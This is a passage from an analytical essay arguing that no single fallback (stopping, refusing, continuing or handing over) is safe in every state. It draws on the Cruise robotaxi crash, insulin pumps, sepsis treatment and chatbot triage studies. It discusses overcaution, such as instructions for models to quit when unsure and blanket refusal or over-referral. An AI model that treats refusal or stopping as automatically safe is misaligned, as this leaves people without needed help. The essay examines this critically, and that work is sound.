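Regret can also hide harm in a state where every option is harmful. If abstaining does 50 units of harm and committing does 60, a system that abstains has zero regret but still does 50 units of harm.

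"Doing nothing" can mean several different actions. For a drone in flight, it could mean cutting the motors and falling, hovering until the battery runs out, or following the last command and flying into a building. These have very different results. For a conversational assistant, it could mean staying silent, giving a stock refusal or closing the chat. The designer has to choose one, and that choice has consequences like any other.

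Instructions to language models can leave out the risk of the fallback itself. Plaut describes an experiment in which models were instructed to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences for any action they might take next. Quitting is also an action, so the instruction makes sense only if quitting is exempt from the test. That exemption is justified only where abandoning a half-finished task does no serious harm.

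### The argument and its premises

The argument against a universal fallback has three premises:

1. The harm an action does depends on the state.
2. Stopping, continuing, refusing and handing over each do serious harm in some realistic state.
3. A system falls back exactly when it is unsure which state it is in.

If all three are true, a system that always uses the same one of these fallbacks will sometimes cause serious harm. A system that chooses among several will sometimes choose wrongly, because it may not know the facts the choice depends on.

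Whether an action causes harm depends on the state in which it is taken. Pushing a cable with a broom is harmless if the cable is a dead telephone line, but may be fatal if it carries mains electricity. Some actions, such as writing a line to a log file, are mild enough to be harmless everywhere. But the assistant still has to do something about the customer while logging, so logging cannot be its whole fallback.

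Each of the four fallbacks is unsafe in some situations. Stopping is dangerous for a car on a railway crossing, and for an insulin pump whose patient needs the next dose. Continuing is dangerous whenever the doubts about the task policy are justified. A bare refusal leaves the customer with the cable no better informed, and it may do more harm to a user who has just mentioned suicide. Handing over fails if nobody is there to take over, or if the person who does has too little time to understand the situation.

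These examples do not cover every possible fallback. A designer might instead have the system slow down, ask a question, or move to a safer place and wait, and each of these would need its own counterexample. The examples also depend on where the designer sets the threshold for serious harm. An assistant that only recommends films could probably refuse any request without crossing that threshold. The premise is therefore well supported for the usual fallbacks in high-stakes settings, but it has not been proven for every possible fallback.

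The argument requires only that a system sometimes has to fall back without knowing the facts that determine which fallback is safe. It does not require that a system fall back exactly when it is unsure. Some fallbacks start because the system knows its state well, as when a robot helicopter detects that it is close to the ground and climbs. A system may also be certain and wrong. A collision in San Francisco in 2023 shows how a system can have to fall back without knowing which fallback is safe.

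### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later filed it with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The investigation mostly concerns what the company told officials after the crash, but its appendix contains a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

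The car had more than one fallback action. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a filing with the federal road safety agency, explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over out of traffic and staying still, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Staying still was right for this collision, but the software classified the impact as coming from the side and chose to pull over.

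Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the timing from the two commissioned analyses. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. At 1.83 seconds it began to move again, and it dragged her at up to 7.7 miles per hour. At 5.8 seconds it slowed down because a wheel was slipping, not because it recognised that someone was trapped, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without that response, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

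Pulling over also offered little benefit. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the car was already in the outermost lane but did not recognise this because of an error in its map data. Exponent concluded that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had misclassified the collision, and that the map error was a contributing factor.

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the name overstates what the term requires. The engineering document that defines it describes a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, so a car can meet the definition with a person trapped beneath it.

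Staying still had also caused problems. Before October 2023, stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic, and Cruise's cars had got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman considers it plausible, though not documented, that criticism of these incidents encouraged designers to make cars clear the road quickly. Blocking a street is usually far less serious than dragging a pedestrian, but blocking an ambulance may lead to a death. Both of the car's fallbacks can therefore do serious harm in realistic situations, which supports the claim that no action is safe everywhere.

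The pedestrian was already injured when the car first stopped, but the car could have avoided injuring her further by staying where it was, so this case is not an example of a state where every option causes harm. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the collision and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place until they could free her. Cruise wrote in its recall filing that its updated software would have kept the car still.

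The case also shows that rules are hard to write in advance, mostly because the failures they must cover can be rare. Cruise estimated that, with the faulty software, a collision that risked serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Quinn Emanuel described the October collision as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. At Cruise's estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between about 5 and 39 per cent, so the company would more likely than not have driven that far without discovering the fault.

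Simulation could have revealed the problem sooner, but only if somebody had thought of the scenario and taken it seriously. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This shows that the designers missed a case, but it doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen it.

The case is most relevant to the premise about uncertainty. The car misjudged what kind of collision had occurred and acted on that judgment without treating it as uncertain. It had last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her, and then its bodywork hid much of her from its laser sensors. The fallback policy relied on the same faulty perception of the scene that had made a fallback necessary. Adding more branches to such a policy helps only if the system can tell which branch applies.

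### Two users who look alike

Suppose it cannot, and the assistant serves two kinds of user, A and B. Ending the conversation seriously harms A and barely affects B, while continuing seriously harms B and barely affects A. The assistant can also bring in a human, but the result depends on whether one is free. The table gives the loss from each action, in invented units where a higher number is worse.

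| Action | Loss for user A | Loss for user B |
|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | 10 | 1 |
| Continue | 1 | 10 |
| Bring in a human, one free | 2 | 2 |
| Bring in a human, none free | 6 | 6 |

Suppose first that the assistant can only end or continue, and that A and B look exactly alike to it. It must then end the conversation with the same probability p for both. The expected losses are:

- for A: 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p;
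- for B: 1p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p.

The two expected losses always add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. A coin toss, with p = 1/2, gives 5.5 for both. No other rule does better in the worse case, including random rules and rules that use anything the assistant observes, as long as it observes the same things for both users. The assistant therefore cannot guarantee an expected loss below 5.5, even though each user has an action with a loss of only 1.

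If one kind of user is more common, the system can use that information to reduce its average loss. If nine users in ten are A, always continuing gives an average loss of 1.9. But every B user loses 10, so the policy seriously harms one user in ten despite its low average loss.

Bringing in a human costs 2 for either user if one is free, which is clearly better than guessing. If nobody is free, it costs 6, which is slightly worse than a coin toss. Suppose the assistant does not know whether anyone is free, and the chance that someone is free is f for both kinds of user. The expected loss from handing over is then

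2f + 6(1 − f) = 6 − 4f,

which is below 5.5 whenever f is more than 1/8. With these numbers, handing over is worth trying even if staff are usually busy. But availability often falls just when people need help. A storm that brings down one cable probably brings down many others, and if the chance of finding an engineer free drops to 5 per cent, the expected loss from handing over rises to 5.8. The assistant would do better to check whether anyone is free before it hands over.

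Better information about the user also helps. Suppose the assistant can ask a question that correctly identifies either kind of user with probability c. If it then acts on the answer, the expected loss for either user is 10 − 9c. At 50 per cent accuracy, the question is useless and the loss is still 5.5. If the answer is correct 8 times out of 9, the loss is 2, the same as when a human is available.

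The example also shows that a safe fallback must be acceptable for every user the assistant might be talking to. The assistant does not need to know which user it is. If a loss above 5 counts as serious, handing over to a human is safe when one is available, but ending the conversation, continuing it, and handing over when nobody is available are not. A designer could add another action, perhaps giving the emergency number and staying in the conversation. If its loss were 3 for both users, it would be a safe fallback even at night, when nobody is available.

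### Is it always safe to ask a human?

Asking for help seems to be an exception to this argument, because it leaves the dangerous choice to someone who understands the situation better. In the two-user example, it works well when someone is free to help. Koopman thinks a safety supervisor inside the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps avoided the first impact by slowing down earlier. When a competent person is present and has time to act, handing over to them is often the best fallback available.

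But the system has to do something while it waits for a human. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the collision, but it was already pulling over, too late for them to prevent the manoeuvre. The car should have waited for them, as Koopman recommends, and on that street waiting would have been much safer than moving. In other places, such as a railway crossing, waiting is dangerous, and asking a human does not settle what the system should do in the next few seconds.

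The person also needs the right information and has to act on it. Remote operators saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. But about 20 minutes after the collision, Cruise's incident team classed it as minor because the remote staff had described it that way. Koopman found no indication that anyone at the company or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the collision from a bystander.

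Plaut accepts that a supervisor may decide to take the risk. He responds to the shortage of supervisors by arguing that nobody should deploy systems in high-stakes settings unless they can at least partly supervise them, though he expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway. This is sound advice, but it makes the safety of asking a supervisor depend on staffing, so a fallback that is safe when ten engineers are on duty may be unsafe at midnight when nobody is.

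### Harm by omission

Stopping or refusing can be unsafe even if causing harm is morally worse than letting it happen, as many people think. A designer who holds this view might prefer a system that stops or refuses, because any harm that follows is then only an omission. But safety here depends on how much harm follows from each action, and a customer's death is just as much harm after a refusal as after bad advice.

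The view could still affect which harm a designer chooses to risk. In the two-user example without a human, suppose the designer regards continuing as an action and ending as an omission, and so counts harm from continuing double. The weighted losses from continuing become 2 for A and 20 for B. The larger of the two expected weighted losses is now lowest when the assistant ends the conversation two times out of three. In the original units, A's expected loss rises from 5.5 to 7 and B's falls from 5.5 to 4, so the preference for omissions shifts harm from B to A without reducing the total.

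A fallback is also probably not a mere omission. Its designer decides in advance what the system will do in thousands of cases and can foresee some of the results, whereas a bystander who fails to help has usually made no earlier decision about the case. The company has also invited customers to rely on its assistant, and a customer who spends ten minutes describing the cable to it may have put off calling anyone else. If the assistant then closes the chat, the company bears some responsibility for the delay.

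### Knowing enough for one domain

A more serious objection is that a system can lack a lot of information and still have enough to choose a good fallback. The Cruise car could have done so without the pedestrian's exact position, because it had been tracking someone nearby, had lost track of her and had then hit something that its software treated as a possible vulnerable road user. Koopman concludes that it should not have moved again without at least an override from remote staff, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. A simple rule like this would have prevented the dragging even if the car had misclassified the impact.

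This objection is largely right. The two-user example supports it, since a system needs only one action that is acceptable in every state it cannot rule out. In a limited domain such an action may well exist, and engineers can test it. The argument does not show that a hospital, a taxi company or an electricity supplier cannot find a fallback good enough for its own purposes.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on where the system operates. A self-driving car that stays still after a collision may be safe on a city street where the speed limit is 25 miles per hour and emergency crews arrive within minutes. On an unlit motorway, where other vehicles approach at 70 miles per hour, a stationary car may cause another collision. If a company extends its service from the city to the motorway, its fallback may stop being safe even though the software hasn't changed. The system would also need to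 recognise that it had left the conditions its designers chose the fallback for, which may be hard for the same reasons it needed a fallback.

The objection therefore shows that safe fallbacks are possible, but not that any one fallback is safe everywhere. Anyone who claims that a fallback is safe should state where it is safe, what the system must be able to observe, and who has to be available.

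### The EU AI Act's "safe state"

European law leaves much of what counts as a safe state undefined. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in medicine, hiring and policing. Providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows the system to "come to a halt in a safe state".

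This requirement is more careful than a demand for an off switch, because it accounts for systems that might halt in an unsafe state. But the Act does not define a safe state, and the requirement appears to depend on the system being able to reach one. If every available action does serious harm, no button can literally meet the requirement, although the words "appropriate and proportionate" may leave some room for such cases.

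Providers and standards bodies will probably have to define what counts as a safe state and how long it must remain safe. A hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs low, and a customer whom an assistant has placed in a queue for an engineer is safe only while willing to wait indoors.

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own legislation, but the Cruise collision shows how a short definition of "safe state" can fail. If the definition had been "stationary and in the outermost lane", the car would have met it when it first stopped, and again when it stopped 20 feet further on with the pedestrian still underneath.

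## Medical systems: when stopping, continuing or handing over is safe

If a limited domain can have its own safe fallback, medicine should be one of the easier places to find one, because many medical tasks are narrow, doctors already know most of the dangers, and a trained person is often nearby. Three tasks test this expectation: running an insulin pump, choosing treatment for sepsis, and telling people how urgently their symptoms need a doctor.

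### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that estimates blood sugar every few minutes, a pump that delivers insulin under the skin, and an algorithm that adjusts the pump based on the sensor's readings. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death. Too little causes high blood sugar and then ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids called ketones in the blood, which can also kill.

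When the sensor fails or its readings become implausible, the system can suspend insulin, return to a preset rate, or alert the user. Commercial systems generally return to the preset rate and sound an alert, and suspend insulin only when they predict low blood sugar.

Suspending insulin protects against an overdose, which can do harm quickly, but it is safe only for a time. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a guideline from the Joint British Diabetes Societies, explains that people on pumps do not usually take any long-acting insulin, so ketoacidosis can develop very quickly after an interruption. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents* puts the time for ketones to appear at four to six hours. A one-hour suspension therefore has very different effects from an eight-hour one, although the command to the pump is the same. A designer who writes "if in doubt,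 suspend" must also decide when insulin should resume, and the system's uncertainty may be just as high by then.

If the sensor is wrong, suspending insulin can be harmful from the start. In *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience*, a woman who had lived with diabetes for about 20 years described getting "urgently low" alerts when she did not feel low. A finger-prick test read 400, about four times a normal level. She thought treating the supposed low could easily have put her into ketoacidosis. Like the Cruise car's fallback, a pump that relied on the same sensor would have acted on wrong information, cutting her insulin when she needed more.

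Returning to a preset rate avoids a long gap in insulin, but the rate isn't adjusted to the patient's current condition. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed-loop system over 3–4 weeks*, which pools several early trials, reports two adults who had severe low blood sugar about an hour after the system lost its wireless connection to the pump. Before the connection dropped, the algorithm had suspended insulin because it predicted a low. A pump that returns to its preset rate after such a failure would resume insulin despite the predicted low. The lost connection was probably not the only cause. One of the two had been unusually active that day, and the other had probably received too much insulin while changing the infusion set. Both recovered fully.

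The best response depends on what has gone wrong:

| What is happening | Suspend insulin | Use a preset rate | Alert the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar is falling | Protects for a few hours | May make the low worse | Works if the user wakes and takes sugar |
| Blood sugar is high, but the sensor shows a low | Leads towards ketoacidosis | Slows the rise | Works if the user checks with a finger prick |
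| The tube is blocked | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Works if the user can replace the tube or inject |

When the tube is blocked, no insulin reaches the patient whatever the algorithm decides, so handing over to a person is the only useful response. But the two adults in the overnight trials had a history of not noticing low blood sugar, which makes them unreliable people to hand over to while they sleep.

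Whether an alert is a safe fallback also depends on the equipment the user has with them. The British guideline notes that manufacturers can typically replace a broken pump within 24 hours. Ketones appear within a few hours, so the guideline advises all pump users to keep a supply of insulin pens. A second woman in the interview study had no backup with her when the place where her pump delivered insulin failed. By the time she got home and changed it, she was in ketoacidosis and had to go to hospital.

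With training and supplies, the combination seems to work well. *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports 0.24 cases of ketoacidosis and 2.04 cases of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years. Participants had 0.31 device faults per month, which is roughly 370 per 100 person-years, or about 1,500 for every case of ketoacidosis. Not all of these faults interrupt insulin, but users must have dealt with many of them in time. The only case of ketoacidosis followed a suspected failure of the infusion set.

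*Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* studied the same kind of device in much younger patients and found 52 episodes of high blood sugar with ketones, 43 of which the investigators classed as related or possibly related to the device. Only one child developed ketoacidosis, after a viral infection. The most likely explanation is that parents stepped in during the other episodes, though the figures don't prove it.

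Families in a trial probably get more help than most. A joint position statement by the European and American diabetes associations, *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, calls for training and follow-up suited to each person. It also warns that an algorithm with the same settings for everyone may be less safe for people who regularly do extreme or intermittent exercise.

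Insulin delivery therefore supports the objection that one domain can have a good fallback. The fallback policy combines a time limit on suspension, a preset rate, an alarm, and a person who has an insulin pen and knows how to use it. The same software is much less safe without that person or the pen.

### Sepsis and learning from records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care give fluids into a vein and often vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while too much fluid can collect in the lungs. Doctors revise the doses repeatedly over several days, so the problem suits reinforcement learning, but trial and error on patients is unacceptable because the wrong dose can harm them.

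The "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and his colleagues published in 2018, was an attempt to avoid this problem. It learned from the records of past patients, without treating anyone. Each record gave a patient's state at successive times, the doses that doctors chose and whether the patient lived. The algorithm used these records to estimate which dose led to the best results in each state. According to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in intensive care, the treatment strategies the algorithm identified differed from existing ones.

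Learning from past records lets an algorithm study doses that doctors have already tried instead of experimenting on patients, but the records contain few examples of treatments that doctors rarely give. Suppose that 10,000 patients were in similar states and doctors gave only ten of them a very high dose. If seven of the ten survived, the observed survival rate is 70 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. For a dose that no doctor ever gave, the records contain no direct evidence, and any estimate comes from the algorithm's assumptions.

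The problem gets worse when the algorithm picks the dose with the best apparent result. Suppose there are 20 rarely used treatments, that each was given to ten patients, and that the true survival rate is 60 per cent for every one. The chance that a particular treatment shows nine or ten survivors is 4.6 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.046)^20 ≈ 0.61.

More often than not, then, the algorithm would find a treatment that seems to save at least 90 per cent of patients but is no better than the others. An optimistic bandit algorithm would try the treatment and correct its estimate, but a system that learns only from a fixed set of records cannot. If a hospital follows the system's advice, the first real test of the treatment is on patients.

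Suitable records are even rarer when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. Suppose that doctors choose doses every four hours for two days, making 12 decisions, and that each decision has a 50 per cent chance of matching the new policy's. If the matches are independent, the chance that a patient received the new policy's treatment throughout is 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096. In 10,000 records there would be about two such patients, compared with about 2,800 if the chance of each match were 90 per cent. One standard method of evaluation gives extra weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. It works well for a policy that nearly copies the doctors, but for a policy that departs from them, the result may depend on whether two patients survived.

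Data on even common treatments can mislead, because doctors don't choose treatments at random. For example, a drug might raise survival from 90 to 95 per cent among less ill patients and from 30 to 40 per cent among very ill ones. If doctors mostly give it to the very ill, treated patients can have a lower overall survival rate than untreated ones, even though the drug helps both groups.

| Patients | Received drug | Survived | Did not receive drug | Survived |
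|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| Very ill | 900 | 360 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 455 | 1,000 | 840 |

Overall, 45.5 per cent of those who received the drug survived, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not. An algorithm without data on how ill the patients were would attribute the deaths to the drug and learn to withhold it. A careful analysis compares patients whose recorded severity is similar, but doctors also act on things they notice at the bedside and never write down. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, therefore recommends considering causes and testing on new patients before anyone uses such a system.

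This kind of error makes "when unsure, give nothing" an especially poor fallback for sepsis. Untreated patients in the records often have better outcomes because they were healthier to begin with, so the data can make withholding treatment seem safer than it is. If the patient's blood pressure is collapsing, a dose of zero is one of the most dangerous doses available. Stopping treatment also doesn't return the patient to their state before it began. If a system switched off a vasopressor infusion, the patient's blood pressure could fall within minutes. Keeping the last dose would be safer for a short time but would become less suitable as the patient's condition changed.

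Handing over to a doctor is clearly better than stopping or continuing, and the AI Clinician only made recommendations anyway. Yet the doctor may not know the best dose. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that recent trials have not settled whether early fluids should be generous or restrictive. A doctor can still examine the patient at the bedside, take responsibility for their care and follow a standard of care with known results, which is the trusted baseline the system falls back on.

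A handover to staff also has to happen at the right time. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* compares two systems that warn staff about possible sepsis. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters with one of them, TREWS, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Staff may have responded differently to different kinds of patient, so the alerts may not have caused the whole difference. The other, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, did badly in an independent test. It detected only 33 per cent of cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, which is about seven false alarms for each true one.

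Those are warning systems, and recommending treatment is a further step. According to the review of sepsis fluids, most of the evidence for AI guidance is retrospective, meaning it comes from past records. In the review's assessment, decision support for doctors is acceptable at this stage, but stronger evidence is needed before any system acts without supervision. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* likewise reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

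### Advice about symptoms

A person with chest pain who asks a chatbot what to do may be having a heart attack or may have strained a muscle. The chatbot has to say how soon the person needs care, a task that hospitals call triage. *Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the person needs, which can delay treatment for an emergency. *Over-triage* means advising more urgent care than the person needs, which wastes their time and adds to the queue.

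A simple calculation seems to favour sending nearly everyone to hospital. Let p be the probability of an emergency, and suppose a missed emergency is C times as bad as a needless visit. Reassurance then has an expected cost of p × C and a referral costs (1 − p) × 1, so referral is better whenever

p > 1/(1 + C).

If C is 1,000, the chatbot should refer anyone with a risk above about 0.1 per cent. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) likewise says that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms.

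But the calculation treats the harm of a needless visit as fixed, when it rises as more people make one. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) links crowded emergency departments with higher mortality and reports 155.4 million emergency visits in the United States in 2022. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32 per cent of American adults, or roughly 80 million people, said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. If each of them followed one needless referral a year, emergency visits would rise by about half. A referral that is harmless for a single user could therefore be harmful as a rule for everybody, because patients who need emergency care would wait longer.

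*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines where current chatbots fall between the two extremes. In July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 answered 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Two-thirds came from public enquiries by patients, and a panel of experts wrote the others. A third were emergencies, a third needed care within three days, and a third were less urgent. Before the test, the panel set the right level of care for each question on a five-step scale from "call an ambulance" to "stay at home and watch". Two respiratory physicians then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third physician settled important disagreements.

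The table gives the rates in per cent. The last column uses only the 100 non-emergency questions, since nobody can over-triage an emergency on this scale. The last two rows show what a fixed rule would have scored on the same questions.

| | Under-triage, all 150 | Under-triage, 50 emergencies | Over-triage, all 150 | Over-triage, other 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 8 | 5.3 | 8 |
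| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3 | 16 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3 | 22 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Always send to emergency care | 0 | 0 | up to 67 | up to 100 |
| Always advise staying at home | at least 67 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All three chatbots did far better than either fixed rule. Even so, the best gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of the 50 emergencies, and the worst in 11. These rates are imprecise because there were so few emergencies. The mix of questions is also artificial, since far fewer than a third of real enquiries are likely to be emergencies. Always referring would look worse on a realistic mix. Always reassuring would look deceptively good, because if 1 user in 100 has an emergency, telling all users that they don't have one is correct 99 per cent of the time.

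A company can't simply remove the errors by adding fixed rules either. Rules can make a fallback more predictable, and so easier to test, without making it safe. Heerschap and colleagues compared two versions of a triage tool on 10,030 emergency department cases: a language model with instructions and a model with added rules. The version with rules gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case, while the other was less consistent. But the version with rules under-triaged 29.8 per cent of cases, against 13.1 per cent for the other, while their over-triage rates were similar, at 27.4 and 29.5 per cent. The version with rules also placed 45.1 per cent of the most urgent cases at least two levels too low.

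### Asking, and sending someone elsewhere

A doctor who is unsure would usually ask another question before choosing between hospital and home. Xiao and colleagues sent each question once per conversation and rated the first answer, so their study could not show what a chatbot might have learned by asking. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested this by rebuilding medical conversations so that the patient's information arrived in stages, and having 11 models respond at 269 points. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19 per cent of the time, or 33.5 per cent with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment too early, which may end the conversation before the patient mentions a warning sign.

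The same instruction reduced one kind of error in some models but increased the other. Mistral Large 3 failed to recommend professional care in 47.3 per cent of cases that needed it, and the instruction cut this to 7.5 per cent, but its rate of unnecessary recommendations rose from 16.3 to 43.1 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed in the opposite direction. Its rate of failing to recommend needed care rose from 6.2 to 17.8 per cent, while its rate of unnecessary recommendations fell from 61.8 to 35 per cent. An instruction to be safe evidently does not specify which danger to avoid. The exact figures need some caution because another model, GPT-5.5, helped to write the cases and classified the answers. In a sample of those classifications, one human reviewer agreed with 95 per cent and another with 85 per cent.

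Asking is not always safe either. Someone who reports crushing chest pain and breathlessness needs an ambulance, and asking five questions first would delay it. A system that continues may also give help it should have stopped giving. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes a chatbot that correctly warned a user that only professionals should perform a medical procedure, then gave step-by-step instructions for doing it at home.

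Handing over is especially hard for a chatbot, which usually cannot bring a doctor into the conversation and can only tell the user to find one. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, includes a study in which 53 per cent of patients whom the tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but a designer cannot assume that a patient who is referred will receive care. None of the studies in the review reported serious harm due to AI triage.

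A real handover can also be too slow. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* includes a case of acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye that can destroy sight within hours. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, a British health advice service, recommended a call with a nurse instead of immediate emergency care. The nurse might have recognised the emergency, but saving the patient's sight would have depended on how soon the nurse rang.

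Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that handovers are among the riskiest moments in health care, even between people. They add that a doctor who only monitors an AI system depends on it to recognise difficult cases and pass them on, and they consider current AI much worse at this than at solving hard diagnoses. Researchers have methods for training systems to decide which cases to leave to clinicians, but these methods also need someone to take the cases.

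### How medicine explores on purpose

Doctors must do some exploration to learn whether new treatments work. The rules of a clinical trial limit who takes the risk, how large it may be and how long it continues.

*Equipoise* means real uncertainty among informed doctors about which of the treatments in a trial is better, as there is about early fluids in sepsis. If doctors have good reason to believe that one treatment is worse, they should not assign patients to it merely to confirm this. Under equipoise, a patient who joins a trial does not knowingly give up better care. Laboratory work and smaller trials have usually also put some limit on how bad the new treatment is likely to be. The learner in the Heaven or Hell problem is uncertain too, but it has no such limit on how bad an untried action might be.

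Trials also exclude people for whom the doctors are not in equipoise, such as those allergic to one of the drugs. Participants are told about the risks, agree to take them and may leave. An ethics committee reviews the plan. In emergencies such as sepsis, a patient may be unable to consent, so the committee has to approve another arrangement.

*Stopping rules* state in advance when a trial must end early. Suppose doctors will halt a trial if 3 or more of the first 20 patients suffer a certain serious injury. If the true risk of injury is 30 per cent, the rule stops the trial 96 per cent of the time. If the risk is 5 per cent, which the doctors might accept, the rule stops the trial needlessly 8 per cent of the time. A stricter rule would stop more trials of dangerous treatments, but also more trials of acceptable ones. No such rule protects the first patients, because it takes effect only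 after patients have been injured, in this case three of them.

If investigators test for a difference at five equally spaced points in a trial, each time at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of finding one where none exists rises to about 14 per cent. They therefore set stricter thresholds for early tests, and an independent committee often examines the data so that the people running the trial are not tempted to stop when the results look good by chance.

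With *adaptive allocation*, the trial gives more patients the treatment that seems to be working. Suppose treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and B cures 40 per cent. If 200 patients are split equally, doctors can expect 100 cures. If they split the first 50 equally and then give A to 80 per cent of the others, they can expect 109. But only 55 patients receive B, so the trial measures the difference less precisely. There is also about a 6 per cent chance that B will be ahead after the first 50, in which case the allocation shifts towards the worse treatment. If the outcome is survival after 90 days, the allocation may hardly adapt before the last patient joins. Some bandit algorithms limit how far results may fall below standard care.

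### A trial that randomised toothbrushing prompts

An ordinary trial assigns each person to a treatment once, but a *micro-randomised trial* randomises the same person many times, often to decide whether a phone should send a health prompt at a given moment. When a learning algorithm adjusts the randomisation probabilities as results come in, the trial is an example of an AI system exploring in people's daily lives.

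*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a system that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and an app. Twice a day for 70 days, before the person's usual brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, so the analysis covers 72 people and about 10,000 decisions.

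The algorithm estimated how much a prompt would improve brushing in the participant's current state, using facts such as recent brushing and app use. It used a form of *Thompson sampling*, which chooses an action more often the more likely that action is to be the best one. When the data suggested that a prompt would probably help, the algorithm usually sent one, but sometimes didn't. The reward combined brushing quality with an allowance for later effects, because people who get too many prompts stop noticing them. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its estimates using all participants' data, because 140 decisions are too few to learn much about one person.

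*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the designers also kept the probability of a prompt within a fixed range. This avoids the main weakness of the sepsis records. If the range were from 20 to 80 per cent, for example, every 100 decisions in a given state would include about 20 or more of each action. The researchers would also know the exact probability of each choice, whereas nobody knows how likely a doctor was to choose a particular dose. But the algorithm must sometimes choose the action it estimates to be worse, even late in the trial.

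Oralytics had three fallbacks, written before the trial:

- If a phone could not get the latest schedule of prompts, it followed the last one it had received. Each schedule covered 70 days, so the phone never ran out.
- If the system could not construct a schedule, it decided each prompt by the equivalent of a coin toss.
- If new data were missing or damaged, the system stored what it had but left it out of the next update.

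*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that the trial used all three fallbacks after problems such as missing data and algorithm crashes. MiWaves, a similar trial aimed at cannabis use, also needed its fallbacks. When its algorithm could not update, the system kept using its previous policy.

Oralytics had safe fallbacks mainly because its designers gave it nothing dangerous to do. Tossing a coin to decide whether to send a prompt is sensible because both options are harmless, though it would be an indefensible way to choose a vasopressor dose. Somebody who gets 70 unhelpful prompts in 70 days may be annoyed and delete the app. The coin toss also keeps the probabilities known, so the researchers can still use the data. Following an old schedule is safe too when the prompts are harmless, but it would be unsafe for insulin,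 because a dose that suited the patient this morning may be dangerous tonight.

### What carries over to AI products

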